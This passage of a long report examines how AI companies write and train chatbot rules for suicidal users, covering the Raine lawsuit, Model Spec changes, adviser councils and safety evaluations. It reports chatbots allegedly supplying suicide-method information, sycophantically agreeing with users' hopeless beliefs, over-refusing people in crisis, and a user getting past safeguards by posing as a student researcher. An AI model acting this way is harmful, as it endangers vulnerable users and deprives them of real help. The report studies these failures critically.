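The Raines also see a contradiction between staying in a conversation about suicide and not encouraging suicide. The rules as written do not contradict each other, because a platform-level ban outranks a user-level default, and crisis counsellors routinely keep talking to someone while refusing to help with a plan. But the ranking helps less in a long conversation, because it resolves a conflict only after the model has detected one. A chatbot can move from sympathy to agreement in many small steps, none of which looks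 like a violation.

Their argument about ambiguous messages is stronger. They contend that OpenAI told the model to assume the user's best intentions but forbade it to ask what the user meant. That prohibition appears in the February text under illicit behaviour, not self-harm, and the May 2024 version encouraged clarifying questions when a request was unclear. Still, in both versions OpenAI asked the model to assume good intentions and gave no guidance on how to treat a veiled sign of suicide risk. It added that guidance six months after Adam Raine's death. This supports a claim that the rules were incomplete, not that OpenAI removed a safeguard.

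### Whether the rules describe the training

OpenAI's own statements make it hard to accept the complaint's claim that each new version of the Model Spec reprogrammed ChatGPT. In the May 2024 draft, the company wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although it had drawn parts of the draft from documents already used in training. It released GPT-4o five days later. The default of staying in the conversation may therefore have shaped ChatGPT before May 2024 or only afterwards, and the publication date doesn't show which.

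The February 2025 version carried a similar warning that OpenAI's production models did not yet fully reflect it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, found the same admission in the current text. In its 2026 account of the process, OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. The company usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training can also accidentally instil behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model that gives the right answers in training may also behave differently in new circumstances.

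OpenAI tests its models against other policies as well as the Spec. For the October 2025 update, it graded replies against separate policies on emotional dependence, psychosis and mania. OpenAI keeps the more detailed taxonomies internal. A court that wanted to know what OpenAI trained GPT-4o to do in early 2025 would need those documents, the training data and the date of each model update.

This uncertainty also weakens any defence based on the written ban. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son technical information about suicide methods and urged him to hide a sign of his plans from his family. If it did, it broke both the version of OpenAI's rule against enabling self-harm then in force and the version before it. The failure would then lie more in the training, or in the systems that should have caught the conversation, than in the written rule.

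The rise in his messages after February 2025 is weak evidence about the rule change for the same reason. His condition may have been worsening anyway, and OpenAI was also updating GPT-4o itself. Altman later called the late-March version, among others, too sycophantic. That update is at least as plausible a cause as the rule change, since the models did not fully follow the written rules.

In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had ignored the changes to the Model Spec. The number of referrals matters less than what ChatGPT wrote between them, because a chatbot that gives a helpline number and carries on talking is doing roughly what the default required.

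The texts also provide little evidence of motive. OpenAI's Spec now includes a commitment not to optimise replies for "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment is useful, but it does not show why the company rewrote its rules in 2024. OpenAI's decision to launch the April 2025 update, in which it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, is stronger evidence for the family's view of the company's priorities than the Spec's wording.

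### Fixed prohibitions and judgement

OpenAI uses the term "hard rules" for instructions that users and businesses cannot override. These rules can still need interpretation. A ban on giving suicide instructions is easy to apply when someone asks for them outright, but a ban on enabling self-harm is harder because the model must first determine whether an ordinary question is related to self-harm.

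In one of OpenAI's October 2025 examples, a user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an everyday item that could also be a means of suicide. The approved reply expresses concern, offers crisis resources and doesn't name a shop. A reply that names a shop is a violation, even if it begins with a sentence of sympathy. The same question would deserve a plain answer if the user hadn't mentioned losing their job or being unable to pay the rent.

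A fixed prohibition handles this message badly. A rule that blocks every question about the item would turn away everyone who needs it for ordinary purposes, while one that applies only when a user mentions suicide would let this question through. A rule that requires judgement can distinguish this message from ordinary requests, but the model will sometimes misread the situation. For example, someone who has lost a job and a flat may simply be packing. Giving a helpline number to someone who doesn't want it does much less harm than missing someone at risk, so it makes sense for OpenAI to lean towards caution here.

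In 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to whole conversations, training ChatGPT to connect a harmless-looking request with signs of distress many messages earlier. But context can also mislead the model. After a long exchange about a novel, it might treat a real plan as fiction, whereas a fixed ban would apply throughout the conversation. Fixed rules are also easier to test, because a reply either contains the forbidden information or does not.

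Some clinicians want a fixed reply as well as a fixed ban. According to the Raines' complaint, a group of them published an open letter in September 2025 recommending that whenever someone expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT say that it is not human and cannot give the support they need, then direct them to someone they trust or to 988. OpenAI's Spec treats a very similar reply as a violation. In that reply, the assistant says it is not a therapist and gives the helpline number. Both the clinicians and OpenAI want the chatbot to refer people to help, but they disagree about whether it should do more.

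The man with the job applications would fare differently under each rule. The 2022 wording would not call for a refusal, because he requested nothing, but a model that had learned to avoid the whole subject might still have refused to respond. The clinicians' message might never appear, since he has not openly expressed a suicidal thought. The October 2025 rule covers him, provided the model detects the suicidal thought implied by his remark.

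Worked examples teach a model to recognise such remarks, but Mowshowitz found that many of the new examples in the current Spec give little help with difficult cases because several considerations already settle their answers. The rent example is a good one because a reasonable person could get it wrong.

### How other companies write their rules

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains a short list of hard constraints on matters such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and child sexual abuse material. The list does not include self-harm. Anthropic instead asks Claude to weigh the user's long-term well-being, and to support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

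Anthropic also explains why it distrusts a rule of always recommending professional help when emotions come up, though such a rule would suit many crisis conversations. If Claude were trained to follow it even where it does not serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This is a hypothesis about how training generalises, and OpenAI's practice of writing more specific rules reflects a different judgement. The constitution is firmer on some points. Claude should direct people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business instructs. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs of risk.

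The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its own Claude apps are more specific. By early 2026, they told Claude not to reinforce beliefs that may come from mania or psychosis, and to voice its concern openly. If someone mentions distress and asks for information they could use to harm themselves, the prompts told Claude to withhold it and address the distress, which closely matches OpenAI's rent example. When Claude suspects a crisis, it was told to state its concern and offer resources rather than ask safety-assessment questions, whereas gatekeeper training teaches people to ask directly. These prompts do not apply to products that other businesses build on Claude.

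Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app are much shorter. They list kinds of output Gemini should not produce, including instructions for suicide and other self-harm, such as eating disorders. This is a fixed content prohibition, similar in form to OpenAI's 2022 guideline. It covers requests for instructions, but not people who disclose despair without requesting anything. Gemini's responses to them depend more on Google's unpublished training guidance and its filter than on the public guidelines.

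xAI has published system prompts for its chatbot Grok, but in 2025 these dealt mainly with accuracy, tools and controversial topics. Its acceptable use policy forbids users to seriously harm human life, including their own. That is an odd rule to apply to a suicidal person, because it treats them as a customer breaking the terms and gives the model no guidance on how to reply. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has released model weights, technical papers and terms of use, but no behaviour specification on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

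Meta's published rules for Llama likewise address the businesses and people who use the model, and its leaked content standards set outer limits for its own chatbots. After Reuters reported on those standards in August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. This policy is close to the clear rule the Raines want OpenAI to restore. It gives a chatbot fewer chances to say something harmful to a 16-year-old over hundreds of messages, but it also prevents teenagers who have told nobody else about these problems from discussing them with the chatbot.

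## Choosing the tone and whether to keep talking

OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT should never quit a conversation about suicidal feelings doesn't specify most of how it should reply. A reply can follow the rule and be warm or brisk, agree with or question a user's bleak view of themselves, and ask about suicide or avoid the word. Developers have to decide each of these separately, because a model that does well on one often does badly on another.

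### Three replies to one message

The man with the job applications wrote that he was tired and that everyone would have it easier without him. A developer could train a chatbot to send him any of the invented replies below.

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Stop with a helpline | "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with this, but you can call or text 988 at any hour." |
| Comfort him | "You've carried so much for so long. Of course you feel like a weight on everyone. I'm here all night, and you can tell me anything." |
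| Ask and keep talking | "That sounds like more than tiredness. When you say they'd have it easier without you, are you thinking about suicide? Being worn out can make people feel like a burden when they aren't one. If you are, 988 is open now. Is anyone at home awake?" |

The comforting reply is the warmest, and he might well rate it highest. It is also the most dangerous, because it accepts his belief that he is a burden and presents the chatbot as his company for the night. The helpline reply avoids both mistakes but ends the conversation over one ambiguous remark without finding out what he meant. Asking him directly could startle him if he is only tired, but he can easily say so.

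A developer can allow some kinds of warmth and rule out others. In their study of what chatbots do after a user declines a referral, Nepal and colleagues recorded separately whether a chatbot wrote about staying with the user, its own feelings, or what "we" should do. A developer could use these distinctions to allow "that sounds exhausting" but rule out "I'm here all night".

### Comfort without agreement

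Therapists try to validate a person's pain without endorsing the conclusions the person draws from it. Saltz and Leibowicz give the example of a patient who feels like a burden and a clinician who suggests they look at the evidence together. OpenAI applied the same idea to delusions in a sample reply from October 2025 to a user terrified that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft or outside force can do this, offers grounding exercises, suggests people to contact, and ends with a question about which part feels most frightening. It is clear and kind, but its headings and lists are a lot for a panicking person to read.

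Training a model to do both is hard, because warmer models tend to agree with users more. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer replies. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and the errors included bad medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. The warm models were also more likely to go along with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. They might therefore also agree with a belief such as "nobody would miss me".

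*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in real users' chat logs, chatbots acknowledged painful feelings after 66.2% of messages expressing suicidal thoughts, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56.4%. So at least some replies acknowledged the user's feelings without doing either. In 9.9% of cases, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The study concerned people whose conversations had become delusional, so these rates do not represent ordinary use.

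### Asking directly about suicide

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts, despite a common fear that it will, and may reduce them. It also cites a review of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide openly worked better than those that avoided it. This evidence comes from clinical care, where the person asking can act on the answer.

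A chatbot can also ask too much. Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, warn that a model collecting details of a user's intent, means and plans could cross into clinical assessment. In its prompts of early 2026, Anthropic kept Claude out of that role by instructing it not to ask safety-assessment questions.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used a language model to play a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts in conversations with several chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 nevertheless asked about suicidal intent in its first reply, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Later in its conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro called her wish to escape a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. Each account describes a single conversation, so the accounts are more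 useful as examples of style than as a ranking of the models. Anthropic may have changed its instruction by then, or may not count one direct question as an assessment. Asking one question is a sensible compromise because it can establish whether an ambiguous remark was about suicide without turning the chat into an interview.

### The case for continuing

A hard stop is a reply that gives a helpline number and ends the exchange. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off someone in crisis effectively abandons them, which may be harmful. Clinicians generally try to keep a suicidal person talking. Santos and colleagues point out that an open question shows support, reveals risk factors and gives another person time to step in.

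A hard stop also depends on the user calling the helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected accounts from people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep without calling. Of all respondents, 16% went to sleep after their conversation, which the researchers count as a modest success because the person had not acted on the crisis. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in crises. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the referral distressing.

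Santos and colleagues measured whether chatbots leave the conversation open. Licensed clinicians defined five behaviours they considered the minimum for a safe reply, and experts checked 180 replies from six models for these behaviours. The prompts were single messages about suicide, violence, abuse and psychosis. A score of 1 means every reply showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
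|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk explicitly | Claude 1.0 | Grok, ChatGPT and Llama, all below 0.5 |
| Expressing empathy or concern | ChatGPT 1.0 | Llama 0.33 |
| Encouraging the user to seek help | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 1.0 | Llama and Grok |
| Giving a specific resource | DeepSeek 0.83 | Grok 0 |
| Inviting the user to keep talking | Claude and Grok 0.83 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama 0 |

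The ChatGPT model, GPT-4.1, sounded caring in every reply but never invited the user to keep talking. It told one user who had said they intended to die, "I can't offer the kind of support that you need". This is further evidence that OpenAI's training did not match its rules. Grok usually invited the user to keep talking but never gave a specific resource, which shows that an open conversation is not enough either. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.5's direct question suggests that OpenAI's newer models behave differently.

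Judd and colleagues applied the same five behaviours to longer conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients. They sent seven messages in a row, each revealing a new risk factor such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, and marked which behaviours each reply contained. Of the 829 replies, 14% invited the client to keep talking. By the seventh message, the model was only 16% as likely to do so as at the start, although it named the risk more often as the signs built up. Each message made the conversation both longer and more worrying, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of rising risk.

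Developers cannot fix how chatbots respond to people in crisis just by making models less willing to refuse. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), by Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, tested eight models on social-media posts about suicide and self-harm. Most models rarely refused to engage, but one small model, Phi-4-mini, refused 21% to 28% of the posts. To find out why, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests unrelated to suicide, then subtracted the average for harmless requests. This gave them a direction in the model's activity associated with refusing. The same direction predicted which suicidal posts the model would refuse, which suggests that a model may turn away people in crisis through the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests.

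When the researchers removed that direction from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, explicit refusals almost disappeared, but the replies got worse. On Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one flagged risk rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama. Both models also named the danger of suicide less often. A protocol written with clinicians, with instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking on immediate safety and connecting the person with support, worked far better. Combined with labels describing each post, it cut flagged replies to the Reddit posts to about 2–3% in all eight models. An automated judge scored the replies with a rubric from the same research group, so the protocol may partly have given the models the judge's criteria. The difference is still large enough to suggest that preventing refusals achieves little unless the model also has instructions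 for how to respond.

### The case for stopping

If a chatbot keeps talking, the conversation can run to hundreds of messages, and safeguards weaken as it grows. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then much later give an answer that breaks its rules. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages carrying clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap. Ending the conversation avoids this kind of failure, at least until the user opens a new chat.

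A chatbot can also become too important to the user. Someone who gets patient replies from it at midnight has less reason to wake a family member. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* describes a case in which the chatbot's emotional attunement harmed the user by deepening dependence and making suicidal thoughts seem normal. This can happen even when a reviewer would not call any single reply dangerous.

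These dangers are a stronger reason to limit the purpose of the conversation than to end it at once. A chatbot can keep talking long enough to ask what the person means and help them reach someone else, without presenting itself as ongoing support. But this conclusion comes from judging the replies themselves. The review of youth suicide risk found no prospective research on how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk or whether they seek help, so companies are choosing between these approaches without the most important evidence.

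### How companies limit warmth

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". In one example from its guidance on emotional reliance, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. That question might help the user work out what is missing elsewhere, but it also gives a lonely person another reason to write back. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of this guidance by about 80%, but that estimate does not show whether users became less attached.

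Anthropic has been unusually open about how making a model warmer can make it more sycophantic. It had newer models continue old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, to see whether they would change course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. In a separate test of whole conversations, all three models were much less sycophantic than the older Opus 4.1. In effect, Anthropic accepted that its most capable model at the time would be more pleasant to talk to but worse at correcting a conversation that had already gone wrong, even though someone deep in a delusion needs the correction more.

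### Adults and teenagers

OpenAI thinks how much freedom users have should depend on their age. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company's internal phrase is "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. It should not give suicide instructions by default, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom, so ChatGPT should refuse to flirt and should not discuss suicide or self-harm even in fiction.

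Altman defended the part of this policy that covers adults more forcefully a month later. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* quotes his admission that tighter rules had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users". Fortune (2025) reported that he told critics of his plan to allow erotica that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

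Respect for adults' choices is a good reason to let them pick a blunt or flirtatious chatbot, but it is a weaker guide in a crisis, which can impair their judgement. A crisis also makes the exception for fiction hard to enforce. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards while actively suicidal by presenting his question as student research. A suicidal adult could use a short story in the same way. Banning fiction about suicide would prevent that, but it would also restrict novelists and people who write about despair to cope with it.

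Altman's rule for teenagers is also unclear about emergencies. Read literally, it bars any discussion of suicide, yet OpenAI's December 2025 principles require the model to urge a teenager in imminent danger to get help. A strict rule makes more sense if someone else learns what the teenager said, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts.

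### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People who have come to depend on a chatbot lose something when it is made less warm. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had wanted more time to adapt and had preferred the old model's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI estimated in August that GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, so the company restored a model that it considered less safe for users in crisis.

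OpenAI then limited what those users had regained. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Nick Turley confirmed in late September that the company was rerouting sensitive or emotional chats regardless of which model the user had picked. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o to talk about their feelings could lose its familiar manner just as they opened up.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it and that one woman was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. Campaigners complained of a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

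Attachment was only part of the protest. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from August 2025. About 27% expressed a bond with GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai also found that complaints about lost choice were linked to demands for users' rights, and concluded that the way OpenAI imposed the change had helped turn private grievances into a movement. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they cannot show how common such feelings were. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts, which runs to March 2026, also contains expressions of personal attachment and objections to how OpenAI handled the change.

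It is less certain that the later models lost empathy, as many users claimed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 scripted emotional conversations, using an automated judge to score the replies out of 10. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

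Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a more alert model for a colder one. Their experiment cannot establish that, because they did not ask any users, and they instructed every model to "be warm", which may have hidden the difference people noticed. They also tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a permanent copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew through that interface, so they may have tested a different version. The improvement in crisis detection is more informative than the empathy result, and it suggests that some users were asking for the return of a model more likely to miss that they were in danger.

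Days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to rebuild it. A home-made version may have none of the notices or reviewers that surround ChatGPT, so a company that makes its chatbot less warm too abruptly could push its most attached users towards something less safe. As a compromise, OpenAI let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm and choose a style such as "Friendly". It did not explain in the announcement whether those settings still apply once a conversation turns to suicide.

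## How clinicians and training turn rules into replies

To teach a model how to answer a suicidal user, trainers need examples of good replies and a way of scoring bad ones, because a paragraph in a behaviour specification is not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask mental health specialists to help with this. The specialists often disagree with one another, and the company decides which advice to follow.

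### From a taxonomy to a reward

OpenAI described a five-step process when it updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. Its staff first define a problem by mapping the types of harm, then measure it with tests, user research and data from real conversations. They review their definitions and policies with outside experts, retrain the model and adjust the product, and then measure again.

This work produces the taxonomies. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI's work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression, so the company did not start with depression here. Someone who is severely depressed but not suicidal may therefore fit neither category well. The emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy use from exclusive attachment.

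In this process, outside experts review the definitions only after staff have written them. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with its choice of psychosis and mania, but reviewers can correct a definition more easily than they can notice a harm missing from the list.

OpenAI keeps the detailed taxonomies internal, so this example is invented. An entry for the man with the job applications might read "indirect remark about being a burden, no stated plan". The desired reply would ask what he means and mention human help without ending the conversation. Undesired replies would agree that he is a burden, go back to his CV, or give only a phone number.

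A clinician could write an ideal reply to a message from someone in crisis, and trainers could adjust the model to make similar replies more likely. Nobody can write a reply to every possible message, so developers also use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same message, a grader scores each one, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be another language model that applies written rules.

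Suppose the rules give one point for asking what the man meant, one for mentioning human help, and none to a reply that agrees he is a burden. Of the three invented replies in the previous section, the one that asks directly about suicide would score two, the one that stops with a helpline would score one, and the comforting one would score zero. If the trainers left out the point for asking, the first two would tie, and training would not reward the model for asking. A small omission like this could produce a model like the GPT-4.1 that Santos and colleagues tested, which sounded caring but never invited anyone to keep talking.

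OpenAI has confirmed that clinicians write ideal replies, that the taxonomies help staff teach the model and track its performance, and that language models grade replies in its tests. The company did not explain how it sets the rewards for these conversations, or how much weight the clinicians' replies carry relative to other training data.

### How Anthropic decides what to reward

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It decides which replies are appropriate using people's feedback about how Claude should act and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations.

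People's preferences and Anthropic's own ideas about Claude's character can conflict. People often like replies that agree with them, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic's ideas can correct for this, but users then depend more on the company's judgement. Anthropic doesn't say how it weighs the two.

Outside specialists, including some in mental health, help Anthropic look for gaps in its policies. They identify areas of concern, and the company then tests how its models respond to difficult prompts in those areas. Anthropic says the findings shape its policies, training and detection systems.

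### What the outside experts do

OpenAI's largest group of advisers is its Global Physician Network, which in October 2025 had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, including psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, contributed to that month's update. Each did at least one of four jobs:

- writing ideal replies to prompts about mental health
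- analysing the model's replies from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of replies from different models
- giving general guidance and feedback

OpenAI did not say how many people did each job, so the total could include both a psychiatrist who wrote dozens of replies and one who only commented on the general approach. Members of the network also helped build tests that OpenAI runs on new models before release.

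The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is much smaller and less involved in individual replies. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), its members advise OpenAI, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. Some helped the company decide which parental controls to build first, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress.

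The American Psychological Association (APA) reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles for teenagers and took on a wider role in August 2026. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) lists planned guides for parents, resources for clinicians and school psychologists, and meetings with teenagers and families. OpenAI expects the work to inform its safeguards over time, but the plans do not include rating ChatGPT's replies.

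Advisers also appear in OpenAI's publicity. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen, and credited the network, the council and the APA with guidance. In the announcement, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, and a council member, Munmun De Choudhury, praised the feature. Their praise may well have been deserved, but publicly praising a product can make it more awkward to criticise later.

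Anthropic relies on fewer named partners. ThroughLine advises on when and how a model should respond to someone who mentions self-harm, partly so that Claude does not refuse to engage or misread what the person wants. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts to advise on Claude's training, product design and testing. People with that experience can point out problems a clinician might miss, such as a reply that sounds to them like the first step towards an involuntary hospital stay.

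### Who chooses the advisers and what happened when they objected

OpenAI chose the members of its council and did not say in its announcement whether it pays them. Anthropic also gave no financial terms in its posts about ThroughLine and the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Readers would need to know about any payment to judge how independent an adviser is. Payment would not make the advice worthless, since writing and rating hundreds of replies is skilled work.

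Neither company describes any power for outside experts to block a release. When OpenAI introduced the council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". That is reasonable, because the company will answer for the product, but it means the council has to persuade executives who may want something else.

The first serious disagreement began on 14 October 2025, the day OpenAI introduced the council. Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he had not warned his staff.

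All eight council members opposed the plan, known as adult mode, but OpenAI kept working on it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which also draws on the Journal, reports that the members warned of unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and expected minors to gain access to the feature. One member cited people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

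The warning about minors was well founded, since OpenAI's age-checking system was at one point classifying about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. At that error rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, saying it wanted to focus on other products first but still planned to release it. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from all three groups. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only that the feature was "on hold", and the company said it would wait for long-term research.

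The council's unanimous opposition was not enough to stop the project. OpenAI gave way five months after Altman's announcement, when employees and investors were also objecting and the age checks were not working. According to Business Today (2026), employees and investors were worried about emotional dependence and minors seeing explicit content, the same two concerns the council had raised. The council may have been right early but still have needed people with more leverage to make the same case.

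One of the original members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being now works for the company. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford among the first eight members. OpenAI's page now lists six, without either of them. By August 2026, Johansen was OpenAI's head of product policy for mental health and well-being. In that job she can influence decisions directly, but the council has lost a member who could oppose the company without risking her job.

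### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI measured the October 2025 update in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated replies to difficult conversations from the new GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the new model and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated how often replies in ordinary use fell short of its taxonomies.

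| Area | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Replies rated | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in ordinary use since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 677 | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

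The clinicians' percentages are relative, so a 40% reduction could mean a fall from 40 undesired replies in a hundred to 24, or from ten to six. OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. Knowing could have affected their ratings.

All three methods showed an improvement, but the clinicians' ratings showed a smaller one than the automated grader's results. On the mental health test, the automated results showed failures falling from 73% to 8%, a cut of almost 90%, whereas the clinicians' ratings showed a cut of 39%. The difference is more surprising because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the automated test was the August GPT-5. OpenAI had estimated that GPT-4o was the worse of the two in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians should have found a larger improvement.

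The way OpenAI built its tests may explain part of the gap. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff built them around cases in which existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". A test made from one model's failures will make that model look bad and almost any other model look better by comparison. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, and the size of the improvement from 27% to 92% doesn't either.

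The grader may explain another part of the gap between the automated and clinician results. OpenAI's taxonomies guided both the training and the scoring, so the new model may have learned to score well on the automated test in ways that matter less to a clinician. The suicide results are more convincing than the others because the two methods differ less, with failures falling by about 61% on the automated test and by 52% in the clinicians' ratings.

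The addendum also reports a narrower measure, which only checks whether a reply contains something OpenAI's policies forbid, so a cold or useless reply can pass. After the update, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on difficult prompts in which users expressed an intention to harm themselves. On prompts about self-harm instructions, it rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, which means the model still failed about one in nine.

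OpenAI has since added its mental health and emotional reliance tests to its standard pre-release checks, as its GPT-5.1 system card confirms. This closes one of the gaps in its launch process that the GPT-4o update exposed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes harder tests of implicit risk. Typically, no single message in the test conversations shows what the user may intend, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. OpenAI ran the tests with and without notes about safety signals from the user's other conversations, and reports significant gains on every set. These tests are closer to the man's midnight message than tests made up of explicit statements would be.

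OpenAI built its rules for users under 18 into Astra's training. The model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas tested, including self-harm and emotional reliance. It improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

The published scores can't establish how far ChatGPT has improved since the October 2025 update. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time, and warns readers not to compare results from different system cards. Each card can show that a model scores higher than the previous one or two, but the cards don't provide a reliable record over several years.

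### How often clinicians agree

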